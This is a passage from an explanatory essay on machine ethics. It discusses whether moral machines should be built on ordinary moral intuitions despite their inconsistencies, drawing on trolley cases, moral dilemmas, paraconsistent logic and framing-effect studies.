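# Inconsistent moral intuitions and whether machines should be built on them

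## The objection, the reply and the kinds of design at issue

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy whose researchers try to build systems that take moral considerations into account when deciding what to do. A care robot may have to choose between reminding a patient again to take a pill and leaving him in peace, and a driverless car between two ways of crashing. To determine the right choice, designers have mostly started from either the moral judgments and concepts of ordinary people or the theories of philosophers. Critics of the first approach object that ordinary moral judgments are inconsistent or plainly irrational, and that a machine built on them would be no better. Defenders reply that ethical theories do not agree with one another either.

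A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious inference from other beliefs. Someone who hears that a nurse read a patient's diary aloud at a party thinks "that was wrong" before thinking of any principle. A folk concept is a concept, such as blame, intention or self, as people without philosophical training use it. People explain their moral intuitions in folk concepts, as when they say that someone is to blame because he meant to do it.

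An ethical theory is a set of general principles that are supposed to yield verdicts on particular cases. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences; utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures consequences by everyone's well-being. Deontology holds that people have duties, such as the duty not to kill, which can forbid an act even when it would do more good than harm. Virtue ethics holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do.

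Philosophers and psychologists often test intuitions and theories on two stories about a runaway trolley that is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of throwing the switch and condemn the push. A simple consequentialist finds this hard to defend, since both acts kill one person and save five. A deontologist may find it sensible, because the push uses the man's body as a means, while the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the others. Whether the two verdicts look inconsistent therefore depends on the moral theory of the person judging them.

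### Bello and Bringsjord's proposal

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, asked machine ethicists to keep whatever they propose for a machine consistent with the empirical data on how people make moral judgments.

They begin by arguing that any machine that makes moral judgments has to use concepts of free will, of a person, and of moral agency and patienthood (a moral agent can do wrong, and a moral patient can be wronged). Philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these, and Bello and Bringsjord write that "no agreement seems forthcoming". On free will, for example, some philosophers hold that a person acts freely as long as she acts on her own reasons, even if earlier causes fixed what those reasons would be, while others hold that such causes rule freedom out. Both camps know the same facts about brains and behaviour, so more facts of that kind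 may not settle the matter. Yet an engineer who wants a machine to tell an excuse from a lie can't wait for philosophers to agree.

Bello and Bringsjord doubt that anyone will build a machine that both always does the right thing by some general ethic and can explain itself in terms that "a human confederate" would understand. Suppose a hospital robot breaks a promise to a patient because it calculates that doing so would slightly increase total welfare. It may report the calculation accurately, but the patient wants to know whether the robot meant to deceive her and whether it had a choice, and those questions use folk concepts. People who work beside a machine also have to predict what it will do and decide whether to trust it after a mistake, and they will do both in the terms they use for other people.

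Their "tentative solution" is to study the folk concepts behind people's moral intuitions and how those concepts depend on human cognitive architecture, the underlying systems for memory, attention and reasoning about other minds. They contrast this approach with the rational-actor models common in philosophical ethics, which describe an ideal chooser and omit how actual minds work. As a first trial, they built a computational model of people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility.

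They knew that the intuitions vary, and hypothesised that a good part of the variation in people's answers comes from the interplay between mindreading (working out what others think and want) and the way the mind organises knowledge. They treated the variation as something to explain and a possible clue to how the mind works. That is a respectable scientific attitude, but even with a model that predicts exactly when people's judgments will shift, an engineer would still have to decide which of those judgments a machine should act on.

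### Whose judgments, and for what purpose

A designer who wants to use moral judgments must decide whose to use. The most democratic choice is everyone's, or at least those of a large sample of people without special training. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the systems researchers had built by then, calls this source folk morality and lists three difficulties with it. Designers must decide whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. All three difficulties would remain even if each person's judgments were perfectly consistent.

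Other designers turn to experts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, train programs on the judgments of professional ethicists. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics, they want to draw principles from cases that applied ethicists find clear, and to give machines no autonomy where the ethicists have no consensus. This is still intuition-based design, since the principles come from judgments about cases. It escapes the charge of inconsistency only if experts judge more consistently than other people. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, deny that it escapes the charge. They cite experiments in which moral intuitions respond to morally irrelevant cues, and others in which professional ethicists' intuitions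 hardly differ from those of the public.

Theory-based design derives the machine's decisions from principles rather than from judgments about cases. Hooker and Kim have worked out a deontological version in formal logic. Della Foresta, in an essay that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in 2020, favours consequentialism because he thinks it is already close to being an algorithm: list the options, estimate the good and bad each would bring, and pick the best. He argues that a machine would do this arithmetic more reliably and impartially than people do. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, however, says in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral* that his own team is not trying to build its favourite moral theory into a machine.

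The word "use" also needs some care, because moral judgments can do quite different jobs in a design.

Moral intuitions can be the target the system has to match. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that returns a moral verdict on any situation a user types in, as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact judge to be right. By that standard, Delphi succeeds when its answers agree with people's answers. If people contradict themselves, a faithful copy will too, and the contradictions don't make it a worse copy. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, rejects the description. It argues that a system that issues a verdict on any situation is telling its users what to do, which makes it an inconsistent normative model.

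Intuitions can be evidence of what is right. A designer who uses them this way wants the correct answer, and consults people's judgments because she thinks they tend to point towards it. The Andersons do this, following W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher who compared the convictions of thoughtful and educated people to the sense-perceptions from which a natural science starts. Inconsistency matters much more in this case, because if two judgments cannot both be correct, at least one of them is wrong.

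Intuitions can also serve as a constraint, a limit on what people will understand and accept. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* recommends that designers begin with ethical theory, adapt it to the particular domain, and only then discuss whether users accept the result and how far it departs from accepted norms. Suppose a hospital adopts a scheduling program that follows a defensible principle, but the nurses refuse to work with it because they find its decisions callous. Their refusal limits what the hospital can do, whether or not they are right. Bello and Bringsjord's demand for understandable explanations is largely a constraint of this kind. Intuitions can still serve as a constraint when they are somewhat inconsistent, but if people react differently to the same decision on different days, it is hard for a designer to say where the limit lies.

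### The objection in premises

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. A system built on ordinary intuitions inherits their inconsistencies.
2. These inconsistencies are errors.
3. A system built on an ethical theory would do better.
4. Therefore, design should not rest on intuitions.

The philosopher Derek Leben gives a reason for the first premise in his book *Ethics for Robots* (2018). *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reports that his argument starts from moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of human minds. If morality comes only from human cognition, then a machine has no independent moral truth to find and can only "regurgitate" the imperfect and inconsistent judgments it learned from watching people. The premise does not depend on anti-realism, because a realist can also accept it for any system that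 simply copies what people say. It is less obvious for a system whose designers correct the judgments first, or use them only as a check.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. Judgments that are inconsistent in the strict sense cannot all be correct, so at least one must be mistaken. The objector still has to show that a given pair of verdicts really is inconsistent, and the trolley cases suggest that this can take a lot of argument. For someone who relies on Leben's route to the first premise, it is also unclear what the mistaken judgment is mistaken about if there are no moral facts beyond human judgment. An anti-realist can answer that contradicting oneself is a fault by anyone's standards, but that fault lies in the combination of judgments and does not by itself determine which one to give up.

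"Do better" in the third premise could mean that the theory-based system contradicts itself less often, or that it more often does what is right, which is a much stronger claim. A machine that always sided with the taller person would never contradict itself, but it would often do the wrong thing. Della Foresta's essay makes the first kind of claim when it credits Anderson and colleagues with an implementation of utilitarianism that is "consistent, complete and practical", where a complete theory has an answer for every case. Leben is also reported as holding that the historically important theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, are internally consistent. He wants to judge theories by how well they promote cooperation as well, so his case does not rest on consistency alone.

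The conclusion applies only to designs that rest on intuitions. Someone who starts from a theory and then asks the nurses what they think could accept all four lines.

The reply disputes the third premise. A designer who turns from intuitions to theory has to pick a theory, and theorists have not settled which one is right. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states that there is no consensus on the nature of morality, on the key moral values, or on how to decide between competing ethical rules in a specific context. Colin Allen, a philosopher who has written on artificial moral agents, takes a similar view in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). He says people would like a higher principle to settle conflicts between moral considerations, but without one, duties, consequences and dispositions all matter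 and "none is paramount". Bello and Bringsjord's remarks about free will and personhood extend the point to the concepts theorists use to state their principles.

A defender of intuitions can accept the first two premises and still argue that the critic has nothing better to offer. The critic can answer that a machine running on a single theory would at least be consistent, however much theorists disagree. The two sides therefore also differ over whether disagreement between theories is the same kind of defect as contradiction within one person's judgments.

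### How researchers divide

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, surveyed scholars who had published on the ethics of AI. They invited 277 people between June and December 2020, and 50 completed the survey. Each respondent was given 45 statements drawn from the literature. One was that moral machines need something like the moral common sense found in ordinary people. Respondents sorted the statements on a grid from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most), with few places at the ends and many in the middle. The researchers then grouped people who had sorted the statements similarly, which gave five perspectives, and worked out a typical sort for each. The survey's supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the scores.

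| Statement (shortened) | The way forward | Ethical verification | Morally uncertain machines | Human exceptionalism | Machine objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral machines need something like folk moral common sense | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Building in societal preferences is wrong, because it derives an "ought" from an "is" | −3 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Machines should use societal preferences to choose in a dilemma | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
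| Machines must grasp basic moral principles | 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Machines will be better moral agents, since they are free of irrationality and emotional turmoil | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | +4 |

Four of the perspectives score near the middle on folk common sense itself, and one is firmly against it. A middling score is hard to interpret in a forced sort, because it may mean indifference or only that the respondents felt more strongly about other statements. The perspectives divide more sharply over societal preferences. People who see machine ethics as the way forward reject the charge that such preferences are the wrong basis, while two of the more sceptical groups accept it. The machine objectivists object more strongly than anyone to letting societal preferences decide dilemmas, yet they do not accept the usual philosophical reason, that what people prefer does not establish what they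 ought to do. They also think machines will be the better moral agents because machines are free of human irrationality, which is close to the original objection.

That group is based on just three respondents. The method can establish that the views exist and differ, but it does not estimate how many scholars hold each one. Martinho and colleagues call the design of moral machines "a fracturing topic".

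The respondents' comments bear more directly on the argument than the scores do. One respondent in the ethical verification group defended folk concepts much as Bello and Bringsjord do, arguing that praising and blaming depend on being able to predict and explain what others do, which requires an adequate folk theory of agency and intentional action. A machine objectivist hoped that machines would help people step back from their intuitions, which the respondent attributed largely to social preferences. A respondent from the human exceptionalism group suggested that irrationality and emotional turmoil might push people towards good moral agency. Another, from the group most confident about building such machines, wrote that no normative theory is commonly accepted and that people's understanding of what morality is might still change radically.

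## What counts as inconsistent moral judgment

The objection's second premise is that inconsistencies in ordinary moral judgment are errors. This is right when the judgments cannot all be correct. But critics also call people inconsistent for changing their minds, treating similar cases differently, or disagreeing with their neighbours. Only some of these people must have made a mistake, and proving it usually requires a further assumption.

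| What people call inconsistency | Example | What else must be true before it proves an error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Someone judges that a lie was wrong and also that it was not wrong | Nothing |
| Different verdicts on like cases | She condemns one nurse for reading a diary aloud and excuses another | The two cases have no morally relevant difference |
| A principle that clashes with a case verdict | She holds that lying is wrong and approves of a particular lie | She means the principle to have no exceptions |
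| Circular ranking | Ann has a stronger claim to a kidney than Ben, Ben than Carl, and Carl than Ann | "Stronger claim" works like "taller", so that the ranking cannot run in a circle |
| Instability | She approves of an act on Monday and condemns it on Tuesday | The question is the same on both days and has one right answer |
| Disagreement | She approves and her brother condemns | The question has one right answer, and then at least one of them is wrong |

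In the strict sense, "he ought to tell her" contradicts "it is not the case that he ought to tell her". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that it does not formally contradict "he ought not to tell her". Deriving a contradiction from the two oughts requires a further principle, which nearly everyone would accept, that no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

Whether a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case depends on what the person means by the principle. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong, but approves of lying to a violent man who is looking for his wife, has made a mistake somewhere. There is no inconsistency if they think lying is wrong unless something more important is at stake. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates gets Cephalus to see that paying one's debts does not include returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of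 his mind. Few people would call it inconsistent to believe in paying debts and keep the weapon. People seldom mention the exceptions when they state a principle, so asking them in a questionnaire whether lying is wrong can easily make their views look inconsistent when they aren't.

Anyone could escape any charge of inconsistency by inventing an exception for each awkward case. An exception must therefore apply whenever the same circumstances recur.

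### Like cases and relevant differences

That requirement is the like-cases principle. Two cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect must get the same verdict, because an act's features make it right or wrong. If reading the diary aloud was wrong because it betrayed a confidence for the sake of a laugh, another act with all the same relevant features is wrong too. Anyone who denies this must hold that one act can be right and another wrong even though nothing accounts for the difference. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, built much of his theory on a version of the principle, which he called universalizability.

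On its own the principle convicts almost nobody, because any two real cases differ in some way. They happen on different days, to people with different names. A critic who wants to use it has to fill in an argument like this:

1. She judged the first act wrong and the second permissible.
2. The two acts differ only in one feature.
3. That feature is morally irrelevant.
4. Therefore, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken.

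A psychologist can establish the first line by asking her, and the second by writing the two cases carefully. The third is a moral claim, so no experiment can establish it. Framing effects, the subject of the next section, are such useful evidence because the claim is easy to accept there: almost nobody thinks the rightness of an act depends on how a questionnaire describes it. It is much harder to accept for the switch and footbridge cases, where the critic has to deny that using a man's body as a means matters.

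If someone judges two cases differently but can't name a relevant difference between them, that is some reason to suspect there isn't one, but it isn't proof. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule.

The principle also applies to verdicts rather than choices. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one, most people think he may save either. Suppose he saves the one on the left, and a year later, in the same situation, saves the one on the right. His choices differ, but both times he judged that either was permissible. A researcher who allowed only the answers "save left" and "save right" would record a reversal.

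A harder case is a mother who believes that all lives count equally but, when two children are drowning, saves her own daughter. A critic who calls her inconsistent has to say what "count equally" commits her to. If she means that no child's life is worth more than another's, she can consistently add that parents have special duties to their children. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes choosing among equally needy strangers from cases in which somebody has a particular claim on one's help, and a daughter seems to have such a claim on her mother. The mother's choice conflicts with her belief only if "count equally" means that everyone must give every life the same weight in every choice. Many consequentialists would start from something like that, but it is a substantial theory that she may never have accepted.

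To satisfy the like-cases principle, she must judge the other child's mother by the same standard. If she accepts that the other mother, in her place, may save her own child and leave the other, she is treating parenthood as relevant for everybody. If she thinks the permission belongs to her alone, she needs some further difference between herself and the other mother, and it is hard to see what that could be. She might also say that she did the wrong thing and would do it again. Her conduct would then fall short of her judgment, but her judgments would be consistent with each other.

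### Rankings that go round in a circle

Suppose a doctor thinks Ann has a stronger claim to a donated kidney than Ben because she is sicker, Ben has a stronger claim than Carl because he has waited longer, and Carl has a stronger claim than Ann because he has small children to look after. Each comparison sounds reasonable. But if Ann's claim is stronger than Ben's and Ben's is stronger than Carl's, then Ann's should be stronger than Carl's, and the doctor thinks the opposite.

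The "should" depends on transitivity, the rule that if a first thing beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. Most philosophers accept it for comparisons that take everything into account. Larry Temkin, a prominent dissenter, has argued that the considerations that matter may depend on which options are being compared, so a circle need not contain a mistake. Even if he is right, the doctor has a practical problem, because whoever gets the kidney, someone else on her own list had a stronger claim. Economists have developed exact tests for circles in people's choices, and a later section covers the results of applying them to moral decisions.

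### A verdict that changes overnight

Suppose a man decides on Monday that his sister was wrong to put their father in a care home, and on Tuesday that she was right. If the question has one right answer and the situation hasn't changed, the two judgments can't both be correct. But he didn't hold them at the same time, so he was never inconsistent in the sense of holding conflicting judgments.

Whether his change of mind counts as a fault depends on why he changed it. He may have learned overnight that his father had twice left the gas on. In that case, Monday's verdict was reasonable given what he knew, and Tuesday's is a correction. Or he may have learned nothing new but noticed that he would never have blamed a friend for doing the same. That is also a reason to change his verdict, and it comes from the like-cases principle.

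If someone's verdict changes between Monday and Tuesday for no reason, neither verdict is better supported than the other, and a designer who wants evidence of what is right should give less weight to both. The frequency of such changes gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions, answers them again a week later, and changes 20 answers for no reason. Each changed pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10 percent, are wrong. The true number could be much higher, since even a person who repeats every answer could be wrong about all 100. Stability is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

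The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. If 70 people answer yes and 30 answer no to a question with one right answer, at least 30 of them are wrong. Yet each of the 100 may be consistent in their own judgments. The problems this disagreement causes for designers are covered later, in the discussion of systems that combine many people's judgments.

### Two promises and one evening

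Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. She believes she ought to keep each promise, but she can't keep both. Beirlaen (2011) uses this example in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* to explain an argument from a 1965 paper by the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

Williams denied that people in Mary's position are inconsistent. Circumstances, rather than the logic of her beliefs, stop her from keeping both promises. She could have kept them if her first friend's plane had been due at ten. He contrasted her with a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. No conceivable circumstances would let him do both.

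In 1980, the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her definition. The rule "Keep your promises" is consistent by this definition.

Many other sets of rules also pass Marcus's test, including some that a designer would want to reject. A hospital robot's rules could be "do what the doctor asks" and "do what the patient asks". These pass because there is a possible world in which doctors and patients always ask for the same thing. The encyclopedia gives the example of defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and also be candid with the court. These duties would not conflict in a world where no client ever committed perjury, but they do conflict for a lawyer whose client has just lied under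 oath. Anyone who has to act on a set of rules needs to be able to obey them all in the circumstances that actually arise, which is a much stricter standard than Marcus's.

According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus thought a moral code could still guide action if it included a principle that people should avoid getting into conflicts. By that principle, Mary should have checked her diary before making the second promise. The principle is less useful in Marcus's own example of a doctor with two patients who need him equally, since he may have had no way to foresee the conflict.

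Mary's position leads to a contradiction if one adds two principles that many philosophers accept. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. The second is agglomeration, which means that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

1. Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. Mary cannot do both.
4. By agglomeration, lines 1 and 2 imply that she ought to do both.
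5. Since "ought" implies "can", line 3 implies that it is not the case that she ought to do both.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so one of the first three lines or one of the two principles must be rejected. Williams rejected agglomeration. He observed that a person in Mary's place thinks she ought to do each of the two things but doesn't think she ought to do both.

Beirlaen thinks that rejecting agglomeration entirely goes too far. Suppose Smith's country requires him to join the army or do civilian service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to join the army. Clearly he ought to do civilian service, but we can't reach that conclusion without agglomeration, because it requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore suspends the principle only when a person can't fulfil the obligations together. This gives the right answer about both Smith and Mary.

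But the encyclopedia also derives a contradiction without using agglomeration or "ought" implies "can". If Mary ought to be at the gym and also ought to be at the airport, and being at the gym rules out being at the airport, then she ought not to be at the airport. Being there is therefore both obligatory and forbidden. This derivation assumes that no act can be both, and that a person who ought to do something ought to do whatever it brings about. These two principles are harder to give up, and philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas have usually rejected the second.

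Others deny that Mary has two obligations. Brink (1994) argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that her only obligation, all things considered, is to keep one promise or the other. That seems right for a donor who has money for only one of several good charities. It seems less plausible for promises, because each friend has a claim on Mary that no charity has on the donor. Brink's defenders can reply, following *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, that Mary may owe somebody an apology without having done anything wrong.

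Part of the case for real dilemmas comes from how people feel afterwards. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015) gives the argument that guilt is appropriate only if one ought to have acted otherwise, and that in hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever one does, so whatever one did, one ought to have done something else. Hare resisted this argument in his lecture *Moral Conflicts* by distinguishing regret from remorse. A father who rightly breaks a promise to take his children on a picnic should feel regret, as he would if rain had cancelled it, but he has no cause for remorse. Hare conceded some unease about this, since a man who felt no twinge at all might not be a better person for it. On the other side, Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

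The charge that ordinary people are inconsistent can be assessed even though philosophers have not settled whether genuine dilemmas exist. Mary contradicts herself only if she accepts the linking principles as well as the two obligations, and most people have never considered those principles. Cholbi (2016) observes that philosophers who start from the experience of living with one's commitments tend to accept that dilemmas are real, and contrasts them with a rationalist tradition that treats moral practice as a form of human rationality. A critic who cites dilemmas as a sign of popular confusion is already assuming the rationalist view.

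### The author who expects to be wrong

Inconsistency is also different from irrationality. A juror who thinks a defendant is guilty because the defendant has tattoos is irrational, even if none of the juror's beliefs conflict. It is less obvious whether someone can be inconsistent and rational, but *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who seems to be both. He rationally believes each statement in his book, and also that the book contains at least one error.

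An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface, she writes that some errors no doubt remain, because reviewers found errors in all her earlier books. She therefore believes each claim but also believes that they are not all true, and she knows that these beliefs cannot all be correct. Yet leaving out that admission would be arrogant, and withdrawing the claims would throw away hundreds of good ones because of a few bad ones she can't identify.

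Makinson does not use probabilities, but they make the writer's position look quite sensible. If her book makes 300 claims and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 300 are true is about 5 percent. She therefore has good grounds for each claim and also for saying in the preface that the book contains errors.

Makinson tentatively answers that each of her beliefs is rational but the set is not. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since she must change some beliefs to make the set rational but has no basis for choosing which. Cevolani, in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, suggests instead that a rational inquirer can accept a statement that is probably false if it is close to the truth. The whole book, taken as one long statement, could be acceptable in that way.

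Someone with hundreds of moral convictions who admits that some are probably mistaken is in the author's position, and it would be unfair to call her irrational. This defense gets weaker as the conflicting set gets smaller. If *n* judgments cannot all be true, at least one is false, so their average probability of being true is at most (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the author's 300 claims and her preface, the limit is about 99.7 percent, which still lets her be very confident of each one. For three judgments it is 67 percent, and for two that contradict each other it is 50 percent. A person who approves of the switch, condemns the push and sees no relevant difference between them holds three judgments that conflict, given the like-cases principle, and she cannot reasonably be confident of all of them.

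### What a contradiction does to a system of rules

People can live with a contradiction for years, but contradictions are more dangerous in a computer that reasons by classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and university courses. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, which logicians call explosion. If a hospital robot's rules implied both that it must tell a patient her test result and that it does not have to, a robot using classical logic could derive any conclusion from them.

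1. The robot must tell her.
2. It follows that the robot must tell her or it may switch off her ventilator, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.
3. It is not the case that the robot must tell her.
4. Therefore, it may switch off her ventilator.

The last step is the inference a detective makes when she knows that either the butler or the cook did it, rules out the butler, and concludes that it was the cook. Each step is valid, and the same steps would work with any statement in place of the one about the ventilator. An argument is valid in classical logic if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so any conclusion follows from them.

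Scientists do not reason by explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every claim. Niels Bohr's model of the atom was inconsistent with the theory of electromagnetism he used alongside it, but no physicist took it to imply every possible claim about electrons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) recounts. A logic is paraconsistent if it blocks explosion. A person can use such a logic without believing that any contradiction is true. She may only think that an inconsistent theory can deserve repair or study without being absurd, which is how the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* puts the general view. Paraconsistent logic also has a practical use in databases, because clerks make mistakes, different sources supply conflicting records, and no general procedure can find every hidden contradiction.

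One way to block explosion is to let a statement have a third value, "both true and false", which an engineer can read as "the system has been told both". If "the robot must tell her" has that value and "it may switch off her ventilator" is simply false, the first three lines are all at least partly true and the fourth is false, so the argument fails. But in LP, the best-known logic of this kind, the step from "if the patient asks, tell her" and "the patient asks" to "tell her" is also invalid, and a rule-based machine can't do much without that step.

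Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, are designed to avoid that kind of loss. The reasoner assumes its information is consistent and draws the usual conclusions. If it later derives a contradiction among the statements it relied on, it withdraws the conclusions that depended on them and keeps the rest. An older system, which the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948, treats the stored statements as contributions from several speakers who are each consistent but disagree with one another. The system can then hold one speaker's claim and another's denial without joining them into a single contradictory statement, from which everything would follow.

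Obligations can spread much as contradictions do, even in a system that never contradicts itself. Beirlaen's rule combines Mary's obligations whenever she can fulfil them together. She ought to be at the airport, so she ought to be at the airport or sell her car. She also ought to be at the gym. She can be at the gym and still satisfy the either-or obligation by selling her car, so the rule combines the two. But she cannot be at the gym and the airport at once, so she can fulfil the combined obligation only by selling the car, and it seems that she ought to sell it. Beirlaen can block this last step because obligations in his system carry over only to what follows by pure logic, and Mary's inability to be in both places is a fact of geography. He then has to accept that she can be obliged to do something without being obliged to do what it unavoidably brings about.

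Defeasible logics instead start from rules that hold unless something defeats them, which is how people seem to mean "lying is wrong". The robot might have a rule to tell patients their results and a stronger rule not to tell those who have asked not to know. When a result arrives, the robot concludes that it should tell the patient. When it learns that she asked not to know, it withdraws that conclusion, and its rules never contradict each other. If neither rule is stronger, a cautious version of the logic draws no conclusion about telling her, and the robot can still answer questions about her medication. But it will still either tell her or not, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

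## How wording and order change moral judgments

A framing effect occurs when wording, order or setting changes someone's moral judgment although no morally relevant fact has changed. The best-known example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read this description:

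- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Another group read this one:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72 percent of the first group favored A, but only 22 percent of the second favored C. Neither choice is foolish, because the gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the sure option. A cautious person can prefer the sure option and a bolder person the gamble. But it is hard to see why anyone should be more cautious when the options are stated as lives saved than when they are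 stated as deaths.

One answer is that the two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live, which makes A better than the gamble, and could take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die, which makes C worse. Someone who read the sentences that way would be right to choose A and reject C. The wording may also hint at which program to choose, since an official who talks about the lives a program will save sounds as if she recommends it.

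McDonald and colleagues cite several critics who think that supposedly equivalent descriptions convey different information. They reply that the critics would have to show this case by case, and that a change of judgment between two wordings that really are equivalent would still be a sign of unreliability. Their reply is correct, but it doesn't settle how much of the 50-point gap in the disease problem is error.

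### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. According to an intuitionist, someone who sees that it is wrong to torture a child doesn't need an argument for it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, quotes his argument, which has five steps. In slightly simpler words, they are:

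1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

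This conclusion is milder than the objection to intuition-based design. Sinnott-Armstrong lets people keep any intuition they can support with an argument, and he does not claim that the intuitions are false. A designer who treats people's judgments as evidence of what is right could accept all five steps and check the judgments before using them.

He uses "unreliable" to mean likely to be wrong. He declines to give an exact limit, but says a belief is not justified if the person who holds it should see at least a 45 percent chance that it is false.

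Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument and disputes the second and third. She argues that a framing effect does not by itself prove that intuitions are unreliable, just as a bathroom scale can be reliable even if it reads a few grams heavier on damp days. In her view, reliability depends on how likely the frame is to determine a belief, meaning that the person would have held a contrary belief if only the frame had been different. She therefore revises the second step to say that intuitions are unreliable only where framing is *sufficiently likely to determine* them. The third step must then claim that this is so in many circumstances, and she finds that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated the probability.

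She went through the published experiments to estimate it. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron ran one of them in 1996, using a story about a used car. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a defect makes a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles. Kathy asks him which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983, and she buys the car for $4,700.

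Participants read three versions, in which Nick and Kathy were strangers, acquaintances or friends, and rated his behaviour each time on a scale from morally neutral to the most immoral thing a person could do. Half started with the strangers version and half with the friends version. Of those who started with strangers, 88 percent rated the lie as worse when he told it to a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who started with friends. A reasonable person could think that betraying a friend makes the lie worse, or that cheating any buyer is equally bad, but the order of the stories has no bearing on which view is right.

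Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other and gets 22 points. She therefore puts the chance that order determined a given participant's verdict at 22 percent, and the chance that the verdict would have been the same in either order at 78 percent. Across the significant effects in her list, the chance of an unchanged verdict ranges from 60 to 96 percent and averages 80. She is inclined to think that 80 percent is high enough for a belief to count as justified until someone gives a reason against it, though she admits that her intuitions about the cutoff are not very strong.

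She also suspects that these experiments overstate the problem, because most of them use strange dilemmas about which people have no firm views. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes. Even among the trolley cases, some verdicts hardly change with order. In *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), 32 percent of participants thought the agent should not throw the switch when the most acceptable cases came first, compared with 68 percent when the least acceptable came first. The shares who opposed pushing the man off the footbridge were 76 and 80 percent. Each order had only 25 participants, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, framing could distort judgments about hard cases without affecting the judgment that torturing a child is wrong, just as people can misjudge very distant objects and still see well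 in general.

Demaree-Cotton raises two difficulties for her own view. The first is that an average of 20 percent could mean that everyone is at some risk on each judgment, or that a fifth of people follow the frame every time while the rest never do. Someone who would accept being misled occasionally might not accept a one-in-five chance of always being misled. The second is that real situations can contain several frames at once. If three frames acted independently and each had a 20 percent chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one would do so is about 49 percent. She replies that nobody had studied how moral frames combine.

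### What the gap between two groups leaves open

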